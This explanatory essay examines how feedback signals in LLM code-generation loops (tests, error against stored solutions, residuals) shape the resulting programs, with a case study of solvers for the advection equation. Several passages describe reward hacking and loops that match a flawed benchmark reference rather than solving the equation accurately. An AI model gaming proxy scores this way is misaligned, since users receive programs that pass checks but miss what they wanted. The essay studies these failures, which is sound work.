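# How proxy feedback shapes the programs that language models write

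## How a code-generation loop uses feedback

In the simplest use of a large language model (a statistical model of text) for programming, the model writes one program and stops. In a code-generation loop, a computer then runs the program, and an evaluator, which is a piece of code or sometimes a second model, checks the result. The outcome of the check determines which program the loop keeps or what the model writes next. Engineers use these loops to repair software and make it faster, scientists use them to write equation solvers, and mathematicians use them to search for new constructions. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes models in this role as optimisers, which propose new solutions from earlier ones and the feedback on them.

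The feedback signal is whatever the loop reports about a program after checking it, such as an error value, a list of failed tests, a running time, or a written critique. It rarely measures what the user cares about. Someone who asks for a payroll program wants correct pay for every employee in every month, but the loop may check only forty invented payslips. The program's results on those payslips are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the user wants.

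### One run, from prompt to stop

Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, built about as plain a loop as one can build. They took 32 programming exercises from the website LeetCode that four models had most often failed. The first prompt held the problem statement, its constraints, a few sample inputs and an unfinished piece of code. The model returned a program, which is the candidate. LeetCode ran the candidate against its own tests. If the candidate failed, a short message about the failure went into the next prompt, along with every earlier candidate and every earlier message. The loop ended when a candidate passed all the tests or after the tenth attempt. (Zhang and Kothari chose ten because success had levelled off after the eighth attempt in a pilot.)

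The model received more information about wrong answers than about slow programs. When its program gave a wrong answer, the model received the failing input, the expected output and the program's actual output. When its program ran too long, the model received only a notice that the program had exceeded the time limit and an instruction to optimise its time complexity, the rate at which running time grows with input size. This message included no measurement and did not identify the slow part of the program.

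Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, write the same process as a formula. With Q for the task, p for a candidate and f for the feedback on it, the candidate at step t is a draw from

pₜ ~ P(p | Q, (p₀, f₀), (p₁, f₁), …, (pₜ₋₁, fₜ₋₁))

so each attempt depends on the task and on the whole history of attempts and feedback. A loop with no feedback is the case where every f is empty. The earlier programs still sit in the prompt, and the model can still find fault with them.

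Many loops select among candidate programs as well as revise them. Fazliani and Udell (2025), in *PDE-SHARP*, start from 32 candidate solvers for an equation. Running a solver in that setting takes much more compute than reading one, so three language models first judge the code. Each picks the better half and nominates one solver to run. The judges then see how the nominated solvers performed, and each proposes a small edit. The loop runs the edited versions and repeats the process until the gains level off. In *EffiPair* (2026), the next prompt contains a faster program, a slower program and a description of how the two differ in code and in execution. The method also keeps all earlier candidates, so a failed revision cannot destroy the best program so far. A loop can also have a time limit instead of a fixed number of attempts. In *ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built on long optimisation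 contests, models had four hours per problem and received a public score after every attempt.

### Fixed weights and changed weights

In all of these examples, the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine its behaviour, stay the same. The loop uses feedback to choose among candidates or adds it to the next prompt, and the effect ends with the run. One of the main distinctions in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), is whether the effect of feedback lasts beyond the run. The survey also describes intermediate cases, such as systems that save useful procedures in a library outside the model or adjust the weights for a single query.

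Reinforcement learning takes the other route. Here the score becomes a reward, and the training algorithm changes the weights so that highly rewarded programs become more likely. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several programs for one task and compares each program's reward r with the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

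where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model writes eight programs and two pass the tests, with reward 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean is 0.25, the two passing programs get a value of about +1.7 each, and the six others get about −0.6. Training pushes the model towards the first two and away from the rest. If one of the two passed by luck, it gets exactly the same push as the correct one, and the push carries over into later tasks.

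### What the loop maximises and what the user wants

Let p be a candidate program, S(p) its proxy score, and V(p) its intended value, meaning how well it does what the user wants, including unwritten requirements. A loop that returns its best-scoring candidate returns the p with the largest S(p). If another candidate has a larger V(p), there is a proxy mismatch, and the user loses the difference in V. Usually nobody computes this loss because there is no way to measure V, which is also why the loop uses a proxy.

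An evaluator that only passes or fails programs can be wrong in two ways. For example, it can pass a sorting function that sorts incorrectly, or fail one that sorts correctly.

False acceptance means that a wrong program passes. For example, if the only test has the input [3, 1, 2] and the expected output [1, 2, 3], a program that ignores its input and always returns [1, 2, 3] passes, so S(p) is perfect and V(p) is zero. A second test with different numbers would catch this program, but not one that handles short lists correctly and fails on an empty list.

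A false rejection occurs when a correct program fails a test. Suppose the task is to sort people by age, Ann and Cal are both 30, and Bob is 25. The test's stored answer is Bob, Ann, Cal. A program that returns Bob, Cal, Ann has also sorted the list by age, but it fails because its output does not match the stored order. Whether this is a false rejection depends on what the user intended, which cannot be determined from the test alone. If the user needed tied people to keep their original order, and Ann came first, then the program is wrong and the test is right to reject it.

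The usual remedy is a checker, a small program that tests whether an output is valid instead of comparing it with a stored one. For sorting, it would confirm that the ages never decrease and that everyone is still in the list. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), a system that generates tests, lists outputs whose order does not matter among the cases that need a checker. Checkers can also be wrong. In *CodeContests+* (2025), a language model writes the checkers for contest problems. Their mistakes occur mainly in problems with several valid answers, and in most cases the faulty checker rejects a correct answer.

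The false-acceptance rate is the share of incorrect programs that pass, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct programs that fail. Judging a test requires both rates. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, point out that a test with an arbitrary expected output can reject every program, which makes it seem very good at catching bugs. *AetherCode* (2025), a competitive-programming benchmark, treats a test suite as a classifier and measures how many known correct programs it passes and how many known incorrect ones it fails.

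Adding tests lowers the rate of false acceptances but can raise the rate of false rejections. A program that failed the old suite still fails the longer one, so false acceptances can only go down, but a correct program might fail any of the new tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that extra generated tests cut the average share of wrong programs that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%. On 134 of 257 problems, the same tests also lowered the pass rate of solutions that had counted as correct.

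The effect of a false-acceptance rate such as 8.27% depends on how often the model gets the task right. Suppose one candidate in ten is right and the test suite never fails a right program. If the suite accepts 8.27% of wrong programs, about 57% of the programs that pass are right, and if it accepts 2.11%, about 84% are. When only one candidate in a hundred is right, these figures fall to about 11% and 32%. A loop that keeps trying until a program passes will therefore end with a wrong program most often on the hardest tasks, even if the tests' error rate stays the same.

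### How the errors reach a trained model

In training, the same two rates set how much of the signal survives. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, separate the reward that the designer intends from the reward that the checker emits, which is the distinction between V and S again. If the errors strike at random, the useful part of the reward shrinks by the factor

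J = 1 − (false-acceptance rate) − (false-rejection rate)

With rates of 10% and 20%, J is 0.7 and the model mostly learns more slowly. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness.

A weak test suite makes consistent rather than random errors, though, passing the same wrong program every time it appears. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the effect of such errors by training the same small model twice on the same 250 short Python tasks, with the same random seeds and amount of computing. One arm got its reward from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from about a hundred generated tests per task. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on held-out tasks the arm with the stronger tests finished only 0.20 points ahead.

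That result is surprisingly mild, and Gupta and Joshi's review includes a much worse one. In a controlled arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The results probably differ so much because writing "python" earns the false reward on every task, so training can reinforce it everywhere. In Zhang's experiment, each weak test suite let through different wrong programs, which the untrained model already wrote occasionally, so there was no common trick to learn. Zhang's models were small (1 to 1.5 billion weights) and the main comparison ran for 400 training steps, so the mild result may not hold for stronger models, which have more ways to earn a high score without doing the intended task (reward hacking).

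### The kinds of signal

Feedback signals differ in what they require before the loop can start and in what they fail to detect. Here, a reference solution is a stored answer used for comparison, and a residual is the amount by which a proposed solution fails to satisfy its equation.

| Signal | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Error against a reference solution | A stored solution | Errors in the stored solution itself |
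| Residual | The equation, and a way to evaluate it on the output | Conditions outside the equation, unless a separate check covers them |
| Tests | Inputs with expected outputs, or a checker | Behaviour on every other input |
| Speed | A machine, a workload and a separate test of correctness | Whether the output is right; speed on other machines and workloads |
| Mathematical score | A formula that rates each construction | Whether the formula captures the intended problem |
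| The model's own judgement | Only the model | Faults that the model also overlooks when it writes |
| None | Nothing | Anything that only running the program would reveal |

Chen and colleagues rank feedback signals by reliability, with formal proof at the top, followed by tests and other execution results, then learned judges, and finally a model's confidence in itself. They find that the strength of demonstrated improvement roughly follows this order, though they describe this as a pattern in the literature, not a measured law. The ranking doesn't show whether an evaluator tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. On one set of mathematics problems in Gupta and Joshi's review, a rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. A loop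 using either evaluator would discard some correct work, but one using the language model would also pass wrong work to the user.

### A different algorithm, or the same one written better

When only the feedback signal changes and the task and model stay fixed, the loop may settle on a different algorithm or on the same algorithm with fewer mistakes. The two outcomes call for different precautions. If feedback only corrects mistakes, a poor proxy makes the program somewhat worse. But if feedback determines the choice of algorithm, a poor proxy can lead to a program that is built on the wrong idea and may still score very well on the only metric anyone checked.

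Much of the evidence from ordinary programming exercises suggests that models use feedback to refine a program without changing its method. In one of Zhang and Kothari's cases, OpenAI's model o4-mini solved a problem by trying a few promising target values and keeping the best. Its first program missed some values. After two rounds of feedback with failing inputs, it had added enough values for its third program to pass every test, using the same method. The models did worse on failures that called for a new method. They fixed about a third of the wrong answers but only about 20% of the time-limit failures, counting a failure as fixed when the next attempt passed more tests. On one problem, the model DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the time limit ten times in a row. By its sixth attempt, it had rewritten a slow step, which undid earlier changes, to work from a stored list, but the program was still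 too slow.

But the slow programs got the vaguest message in the experiment, so this result may be due as much to the signal as to the model. The wording of feedback can matter on its own. *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) compares two reports of the same failure. One gives the failing input with the expected and actual outputs, and the other names the general property that the program broke. Naming the property led to more successful repairs on every benchmark. In Fazliani and Udell's work on the advection equation, which describes how a flow carries something along, changing the signal changed the type of solver that the loop settled on.

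Success rates alone cannot show whether a feedback signal changes the algorithm a model writes. Tu and colleagues found that test results raised average accuracy on two coding benchmarks from 66.4% without feedback to 75.0%, but accuracy could rise whether or not the algorithm changed. Not every improvement after feedback comes from the feedback, either. When they had GPT-5 classify 6,630 changes from a wrong answer to a right one, across mathematics, coding and knowledge tasks, it attributed 47.7% to the feedback. Finding out whether a signal changes the algorithm requires running the loop more than once with each signal and reading the final programs, because two runs with the same signal can also end with different algorithms by chance.

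## Three feedback signals and three solvers for the same equation

The advection equation describes how a steady flow carries something along without changing its shape. In one dimension it reads

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

where u is the quantity in the flow, x is position, t is time and β is the speed of the flow. TU Delft's *Advection Equation*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a pollutant in a fluid. If u₀(x) is the concentration at the start, the concentration at time t is u₀(x − βt), which is the same profile moved a distance βt downstream. This is the exact solution, and a program can use it without simulating the flow at all.

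Fazliani and Udell ran their loop, PDE-SHARP, on this equation with three feedback signals and got three different solvers. Error feedback gave the lowest benchmark errors, and the solver from that run was the only one of the three that did not use the exact solution.

### How the experiment worked

The task comes from PDEBench, a benchmark for programs that solve equations of this kind. *PDEBENCH* (Takamoto, Praditia and colleagues, 2022) lists 10,000 samples for advection, each with a starting profile and a stored solution at 1,024 grid points and 200 moments in time. The domain runs from 0 to 1 and is periodic, so what flows out at the right end comes back in at the left. Fazliani and Udell used β = 0.1, so by time 2, when the samples end, the profile has moved a fifth of the way around.

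A solver receives the starting profile as a list of values at the grid points, not as a formula, as in *solver_template.py*, the blank function that models fill in for this task in CodePDE, an earlier system. By time 2 the profile has moved 204.8 grid cells, so even a program that uses the exact solution has to interpolate between grid points, which it can do in more than one way.

Before the model writes any code, PDE-SHARP prompts it to work out what type of equation it is solving, whether the equation has an exact solution or splits into easier parts, and which time steps keep a numerical method stable. The model then writes the 32 candidates, and for advection these first attempts used the exact solution.

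The three judges were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1. When the gains levelled off after four rounds, the judges restarted without their earlier discussion and chose again from the original candidates and all the edited versions. Four more rounds followed. With one program per judge in each round, the eight rounds took 24 program runs. The study's four other equations needed three or four rounds each.

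Fazliani and Udell changed what the judges saw after each round. In one version the judges saw the normalised root mean squared error (nRMSE) on 100 validation samples:

nRMSE = (1/S) Σₛ ‖uₛ − ûₛ‖ / ‖uₛ‖

Here S is the number of samples, ûₛ is the solver's output for sample s, and uₛ is the solution it should match. The double bars denote size, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared values over all grid points and times. An nRMSE of 0.001 means that the solver's error is on average a thousandth of the size of the solution. The definition calls uₛ the "true solution", but the loop used PDEBench's stored solution.

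In another version, the judges saw the size of the equation's residual, ∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x. In the third, they saw no numbers and judged the programs by reading the code.

### The three solvers

| Feedback | Final algorithm | Time steps | Work with N grid points |
|---|---|---|---|
| nRMSE | Second-order finite-volume scheme | Many, each moving the profile at most half a cell | Proportional to N per step |
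| Residual | Fourier shift | None | Proportional to N log N per saved time |
| No numbers | Shift with linear interpolation | None | Proportional to N per saved time |

A finite-volume scheme divides the domain into cells and stores the average of u in each one. At each time step, it computes the flow across each cell boundary, subtracts that amount from one cell and adds it to the next. The simplest version treats u as constant within a cell. The solver from the nRMSE run instead fits a sloping line in each cell, a method called MUSCL. This makes the scheme second-order, so halving the cell width cuts the error on a smooth profile to about a quarter. Near sudden jumps, the scheme flattens the slopes to avoid false ripples. With 1,024 cells and β = 0.1, the solver needs at least 410 steps to reach time 2.

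The solver from the residual run writes the starting profile as a sum of sine waves. Moving a wave only changes its phase, so the solver multiplies the coefficient of the wave with n periods by e^(−2πinβt) and adds the waves up again. It can compute the solution at any time directly, so no error builds up over time steps. If the grid is fine enough to represent the profile, the only error is rounding.

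The solver from the run without numbers also moves the profile by βt, but it interpolates linearly between grid points. Its value at grid point i at time 2 is 0.2 times the starting value at point i − 204 plus 0.8 times the starting value at point i − 205.

Two of the three solvers use the same idea and differ only in how they fill in values between grid points. The third, from the nRMSE run, uses a different kind of algorithm.

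### Why the exact solution scored worse

PDEBench's stored solutions are approximate. Takamoto and colleagues give the exact solution in their paper but generated the data with a numerical scheme. They describe it as a second-order upwind finite-difference scheme, as does *Axial Neural Networks for Dimension-Free Foundation Models* (2025), but Fazliani and Udell describe it as a finite-volume scheme. An upwind scheme estimates the slope of u from the side that the flow comes from.

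The difference in name matters little here, because on an evenly spaced one-dimensional grid the two kinds of scheme can lead to the same arithmetic. The nRMSE run in fact ended with a close relative of PDEBench's scheme. Its solver computes the flow across a cell boundary with a formula called the Rusanov flux:

F = β(u_L + u_R)/2 − |β|(u_R − u_L)/2

where u_L and u_R are the estimates of u just left and just right of the boundary. When β is positive, the u_R terms cancel and F = βu_L, which uses only the value from the upwind side. The loop had therefore arrived at a second-order upwind scheme, like the one behind the reference solution.

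Schemes of this kind make small errors that an exact solver does not. The evaluator counts the difference between the two as the exact solver's error.

To illustrate the size, we can replace PDEBench's scheme with Lax–Wendroff, a textbook second-order method with a simple error formula, on the same 1,024 points with β = 0.1. The starting profile is a single sine wave with six periods. The Courant number, ν = βΔt/Δx, is the number of cells the profile crosses in one time step, and here it is 0.5. According to *Neural flux limiter demo*, a course page on such schemes, the scheme becomes unstable if ν exceeds 1.

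Lax–Wendroff moves waves slightly too slowly. As a fraction of the true speed, the shortfall is about

(kΔx)² (1 − ν²) / 6

where k = 2π × 6 ≈ 37.7. With Δx = 1/1024, kΔx is about 0.037 and the shortfall is about 0.00017. By time 2 the true wave has advanced by kβt ≈ 7.5 radians, so the wave in the reference lags behind it by about 0.0013 radians. For a sine wave, a small phase difference in radians is equal to the relative error. An exact solver would therefore appear to have an error of 0.0013 at time 2. Its nRMSE over the whole run would be about 0.0007, because the lag starts at zero and grows steadily.

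PDEBench's scheme is upwind, unlike Lax–Wendroff. The textbook second-order upwind scheme, Beam–Warming, has (1 − ν)(2 − ν) in the formula where Lax–Wendroff has 1 − ν². Both are 0.75 at ν = 0.5, so the drift is the same size, but the wave runs ahead with Beam–Warming and lags with Lax–Wendroff. PDEBench's scheme may differ from both in its details, so this is only an estimate of the order of magnitude. The drift also grows with the cube of the number of periods in the wave. By time 2 it is about 0.000006 for one period and 0.003 for eight.

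### The error floor in practice

Li, Marwah and colleagues (2025) introduced *CodePDE*, the earlier loop that Fazliani and Udell used as a baseline. They also wrote solvers by hand for comparison. For advection they used the exact solution, which had an nRMSE of 0.00103 against PDEBench's data.

CodePDE's own programs reached the same result. In its loop, a model writes 32 solvers, fixes the ones that crash, and then uses the nRMSE of the best five to write 12 improved versions. The best improved version had an nRMSE of 0.000974 for eight of the twelve models in the main results, and 0.00101 for three more. So many models would be unlikely to agree to three digits unless their programs were computing nearly the same thing. This fits Fazliani and Udell's report that the baselines kept to the exact solution even after refinement.

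| Solver or loop | nRMSE on advection |
|---|---|
| Exact solution, written by hand for CodePDE | 0.00103 |
| CodePDE after refinement, eight of twelve models | 0.000974 |
| CodePDE after refinement, best model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.000824 |
| PDE-SHARP, candidates by o3 | 0.000974 |
| PDE-SHARP, candidates by GPT-4o | 0.000611 |
| PDE-SHARP, candidates by DeepSeek-R1 | 0.000524 |

PDE-SHARP's best scores are well below the exact solution's, but this doesn't make its solvers more accurate. Suppose that the programs scoring 0.000974 return the shifted profile, and that both loops used the same test samples. The winning solver, which differs from the stored reference data by 0.000524, must then differ from those programs by at least 0.00045, so its better score comes from departing from the exact solution.

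Fazliani and Udell still count the result as a gain in accuracy. Their headline result is a fourfold average improvement over the baselines, and they name advection as one of the two tasks with especially good results. But they are open about the reason for the gain, and they recommend the finite-volume solver for reproducing the benchmark and the Fourier solver for solving the equation as accurately as possible. Whether the nRMSE run shows a proxy mismatch therefore depends on whether the user wanted to match the benchmark or get the most accurate solution.

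PDEBench's designers had little reason to worry about an error of 0.001 in the reference solution. They built the benchmark mainly for neural networks that learn to imitate a solver, and these networks make larger errors. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the widely used Fourier neural operator has an nRMSE of 0.0077 on advection, and U-Net has 0.05. The reference error became important only when programs could solve the equation more accurately than the benchmark did.

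Researchers still use this setting. *A Bregman Proximal Viewpoint on Neural Operators* (2026) trains networks to predict the profile at time 2 from the profile at time 0, with β = 0.4, and notes that an exact solution exists. The drift is proportional to β at a fixed Courant number, so using β = 0.4 in the illustration would quadruple the drift to about 0.005.

The error floor also hides differences between good solvers. Linear interpolation from the starting profile changes the six-period wave by at most 0.00017. Scored against the Lax–Wendroff reference at time 2, the linear solver and the Fourier solver would both show an error of about 0.0013, although one is exact and the other is not. (Fazliani and Udell call the linear solver first-order and describe its error as growing with time. That would be true of a program that interpolates from each saved time to the next, which would build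 up an error of about 0.003 in this example. A program that always starts from the original profile avoids the build-up.)

### How much the signal decides

Fazliani and Udell call the loop's behaviour "metric-seeking". They write that the same initial programs can lead to fundamentally different algorithms "depending solely on the feedback type given to the judges".

They also compared the three signals on all five of their equations. Besides advection, these were the Burgers equation, in which waves steepen into shocks, a reaction–diffusion equation, the compressible Navier–Stokes equations for gas flow, and Darcy flow, which describes seepage through a porous material. They rated the final solvers by nRMSE and residual. The runs with nRMSE feedback had the lowest nRMSE on every equation.

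This result is unsurprising, since a loop that selects for a score should do well on that score. The comparison supports the practical advice to match the feedback to the final measure, but it does not show that the signal changed the algorithm on the other four equations, because Fazliani and Udell describe the final algorithm for each signal only for advection.

Even for advection, the paper describes only one final solver per signal, so some of the differences could be due to chance. I would put more weight on the nRMSE part of the result, because there is a mechanism to explain it.

 

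Chance is an unlikely explanation for the switch, because the exact solution cannot get below the error floor, while a scheme that resembles the one behind the reference can. The evidence that residual feedback caused the choice of a Fourier shift over linear interpolation is weaker, because both solvers return the shifted profile and one run of each could differ this way by chance.

Other results in the same paper show that nRMSE feedback often fails to move the loop away from the exact solution. Fazliani and Udell report PDE-SHARP's final nRMSE on advection with each of eleven models writing the initial candidates. With six of them, it was below 0.0008. With the other five, including o3 and GPT-5, it was between 0.000974 and 0.00101, the range in which the exact solution scores, so those runs probably kept the exact solution.

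The judges' instructions also affected the final error. In one experiment, seven different panels of judges started from the same 32 candidates and saw the same kind of nRMSE feedback. When the panels could choose their own criteria, their final nRMSE ranged from 0.000611 to 0.000974. When Fazliani and Udell gave them a fixed list of criteria, which included mathematical correctness, numerical stability and accuracy on benchmark problems, all seven panels did worse, with nRMSE ranging from 0.000918 to 0.00173. The list may have made some judges more reluctant to give up the exact solution, but this cannot explain the highest errors, which are larger than the exact solution's.

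CodePDE is another counterexample, since its models also saw the nRMSE and mostly stayed at the floor. Li and colleagues tested two more elaborate search methods on the same task. FunSearch, which evolves a population of programs, reached 0.000984, and AIDE, which explores a tree of possible revisions, reached 0.00103. The difference may be explained by PDE-SHARP's second cycle, in which the judges reconsidered all the programs from scratch. Fazliani and Udell report that this cycle allowed the loop to move from the exact solution to numerical schemes.

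The judges in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025. A newer model might recognise a persistent error of 0.001 as a flaw in the reference and tell the user, or it might match the reference sooner. The experiment doesn't indicate which is more likely.

Calling the Fourier solver exact also needs a qualification. PDEBench's starting profiles are sums of two sine waves with at most eight periods each, which a grid of 1,024 points represents easily. But Takamoto and colleagues randomly altered some profiles. They took the absolute value of some, which leaves sharp corners where the profile crossed zero, and applied a window function to some, which cuts off part of the profile and can leave steep edges. If each change has a 10% chance, as their description suggests, and the two are independent, about 19% of the profiles have at least one change.

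A sharp corner contains waves too short for any grid to represent. When the Fourier solver moves such a profile by a fraction of a cell, it produces small ripples near the corner. The finite-volume scheme suppresses ripples but blurs corners and edges. It may have a real advantage on these profiles, but an average over all samples does not separate that advantage from the one it gains by copying the reference's drift.

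### When the prompt chose the method

The reaction–diffusion results in the same paper point to a different cause. The equation is

∂u/∂t = ν ∂²u/∂x² + ρu(1 − u)

where ν now stands for the strength of diffusion, which spreads u out, and ρ for the speed of the reaction, which makes u grow towards 1. The whole equation has no simple exact solution for an arbitrary starting profile, but the reaction part alone does. After a time Δt, it turns u into

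u / (u + (1 − u)e^(−ρΔt))

A hybrid solver uses this by alternating between an exact step for the reaction and a numerical step for the diffusion. A purely numerical solver approximates both.

Fazliani and Udell removed parts of PDE-SHARP to see which led to the hybrid method. When the opening questions included the stability analysis, all of the solvers were hybrids, with or without the judges' rounds. Without the analysis, only 7% to 13% were hybrids, and the rest were purely numerical. PDE-SHARP selected the method before it received any feedback, and feedback rarely changed it.

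The models in CodePDE had the same difficulty without these questions. Li and colleagues found that they typically used numerical approximations for the reaction too. After refinement with nRMSE feedback, the best of them scored 0.0174, while the hand-written hybrid scored 0.00229. Feedback on their own scores did not lead the models to the hybrid's method.

One possible reason for the contrast with advection is that the advection candidates were already at the error floor, where only a different algorithm could lower the score. A numerical reaction–diffusion solver with an error of 0.1 still has many small faults to correct, so a loop can make progress for a long time without changing the method.

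The wording of the opening questions also made a large difference. Averaged over six models, the final nRMSE on reaction–diffusion was about 0.003 with the standard series of prompts and 0.079 with a single replacement prompt written by GPT-4o. Fazliani and Udell found that the replacement prompts often left out the search for hybrid methods and the detailed stability analysis.

Part of the hybrid's advantage may again come from the reference. Takamoto and colleagues used a piecewise-exact method for the reaction when they generated the PDEBench data, so the reference solution also comes from a hybrid solver. PDE-SHARP's best score, reached with two different models, was 0.00229, the same as CodePDE's hand-written hybrid, so 0.00229 could be another error floor. Unlike in the advection case, though, the hybrid method also has a good mathematical justification, because it removes one source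 of approximation error.

Choosing the hybrid method did not guarantee a good program, and feedback helped here. Fazliani and Udell follow one solver through four rounds, starting with a hybrid that had an error of 0.166. A more accurate way of alternating the two steps raised the error to 0.185. A different diffusion method then raised it to 0.301, partly because the new code handled the periodic boundary incorrectly. In the fourth round, a judge went back to the second version and rewrote the reaction formula in an almost equivalent form, and the error fell to 0.002.

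PDE-SHARP's Reporter, a component that summarizes the loop's work, attributes this improvement to problems in the original formula, which it says subtracts nearly equal numbers and divides by very small ones. But PDEBench scales these profiles so that u lies between 0 and 1, which makes the denominator, u + (1 − u)e^(−ρΔt), a sum of two non-negative numbers. With this solver's tiny time steps, the denominator is always close to 1. The feedback correctly identified the better program, but the Reporter's explanation for its success is probably wrong.

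## What a residual check sees and misses in solvers written by language models

The residual has its simplest form in a linear system. For Ax = b and a guess x̂, it is

r = b − Ax̂

For a differential equation, the solver's output û takes the place of the unknown function, as in the advection residual ∂û/∂t + β ∂û/∂x.

An evaluator can compute a residual from the equation and the output alone. This is useful because most equations in engineering have no known exact solution, and stored numerical solutions can contain errors, as PDEBench's did for advection. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (Wan, Zhang and Sun, 2026), a review, lists residuals, convergence, instability and crashes among the signals that models interpret when they write solvers. *AutoNumerics* (Du, Sun and Yang, 2026) describes a system that writes solvers from plain-language descriptions.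 The system measures the error when an exact solution exists and otherwise usually uses the residual.

### From residual to error

The user wants a small error, and the residual is a proxy for it. Let x be the true solution and e = x − x̂ the error. Because Ax = b,

Ae = Ax − Ax̂ = b − Ax̂ = r

Therefore e = A⁻¹r, and

‖e‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ ‖r‖

where ‖A⁻¹‖ is the largest factor by which A⁻¹ can stretch a vector. If this factor is large, a tiny residual can go with a large error.

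A loop that selects the guess with the smaller residual can keep the one with the larger error. For example, suppose a linear system has a matrix with 1 and 0.000001 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its true solution is (1, 1). The guess (1, 0) has a residual of 0.000001 and an error of 1. The guess (0.999, 1) has a residual of 0.001 and an error of 0.001. The loop keeps the first guess, although its error is a thousand times larger.

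*Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same argument to nonlinear equations. Let σ be the smallest factor by which the equation, linearised at the true solution, scales a small change in the solution. (In the matrix example, σ is 0.000001.) Then some wrong outputs have a residual of at most ε but an error of at least ε/σ. The paper lists high-frequency waves and low-viscosity flows as cases with a small σ. The paper's solver is a neural network that corrects its output step by step. It always reached about the same residual from starting points whose residuals spanned seven orders of magnitude, but the final errors differed.

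The residual can be a worse guide to the error when the equation is chaotic. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos, *WaSP* (2026) finds that the error can exceed the residual and the initial mismatch by a factor that grows exponentially with 1/ν, where ν is a coefficient in the equation. According to *WaSP*, the residual can be a reliable proxy if the evaluator measures it in a strong enough norm, which may mean counting the residual's derivatives as well as its values.

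Advection is a mild case. For an observer moving with the flow, the error changes at a rate equal to the residual, so

error at time t ≤ error at time 0 + t × largest residual so far

If a solver starts from the correct profile and the derivatives are accurate, its error by time 2 is at most twice its largest residual. A residual check alone does not ensure either condition.

### Wrong answers with no residual

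The function u = 0 satisfies the advection equation, because both of its derivatives are zero. So does any other profile that moves at speed β. The only fault of the zero function is that it doesn't match the initial condition, so a loop that reports nothing but the residual has no reason to reject it. (If the equation had a source term, the zero function would leave that term unbalanced and the residual would reveal it.)

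The derivatives are a subtler problem. An evaluator usually has only values on a grid, so it has to estimate derivatives with a difference formula, and the one in the solver is a convenient choice. Consider the first-order upwind scheme, where i counts grid points and n counts time steps:

uᵢⁿ⁺¹ = uᵢⁿ − (βΔt/Δx)(uᵢⁿ − uᵢ₋₁ⁿ)

Rearranging it gives

(uᵢⁿ⁺¹ − uᵢⁿ)/Δt + β(uᵢⁿ − uᵢ₋₁ⁿ)/Δx = 0

The left side is a reasonable finite-difference approximation of the residual. However, it is zero to within rounding error at every point, even if the scheme has distorted the wave, because the program used the same formula to compute the values.

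With 1,024 points, β = 0.1 and a Courant number of 0.5, the scheme multiplies the height of a wave with four periods by cos(4π/1024) at each step. Over the 410 or so steps to time 2, the wave loses about 3% of its height. For a wave of height 1, accurate derivative formulas would give an initial residual of about 0.015. The bound above would then allow an error of 0.03, almost exactly the height the wave lost.

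The upwind formula also penalises the exact solution, which the Fourier shift found under residual feedback computes. An evaluator using this formula would give the exact solution a residual of about 0.015 and the damped wave a residual of zero, so it would rank the damped wave higher.

Du and colleagues require each generated solver to compute and return its own residual. On two-dimensional advection, their system ran five solvers and chose one with a residual of 8.02 × 10⁻¹⁵. The solver it had ranked highest before the run had a residual of 0.00175. The choice may well be right, since the chosen solver uses a Fourier method that suits this problem. But the residuals are not comparable if each program uses its own formula to compute them.

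Their result for the viscous Burgers equation is harder to trust. An implicit finite-difference solver returned a relative residual of 8.95 × 10⁻¹⁴, while the three other problems without an exact solution had residuals between 0.00099 and 0.0022. A finite-difference formula on a practical grid doesn't approximate derivatives to thirteen digits. The residual probably measured how well the solver's output satisfied its own grid equations, which is little evidence that the output was close to the true solution.

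(The reference matters in the same paper too. Du and colleagues report an nRMSE of 4.18 × 10⁻¹⁴ on CodePDE's advection task, far below the exact solution's error floor on PDEBench's stored data, so they almost certainly used a different reference.)

Without viscosity, Burgers' equation adds another difficulty:

∂u/∂t + ∂(u²/2)/∂x = 0

Solutions of the inviscid Burgers equation can contain jumps, where derivatives do not exist. Mathematicians therefore also accept weak solutions, for which the total of u in any interval changes only through the flow u²/2 across its ends. The same starting profile can have several weak solutions.

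For example, start with a block of height 1 on a background of zero, in a periodic domain. In one weak solution, the whole block moves to the right at speed ½. In another, the front edge moves at speed ½ while the rear edge spreads out into a ramp. Both satisfy the equation wherever they are smooth, and both conserve the total of u, but only the one with the ramp is the limit of flows with less and less viscosity. To select it, one needs an entropy condition, here

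∂(u²/2)/∂t + ∂(u³/3)/∂x ≤ 0

which means that the energy u²/2 can disappear at a jump but never appear. The rigid block violates this condition at its rear edge, where it creates energy at a rate of 1/12.

A residual check can also reject good solutions of this equation. Difference formulas applied across a jump give values that grow as the grid gets finer, so a program that keeps a shock sharp may have a larger residual than one that smears it.

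### Residuals for choosing an equation

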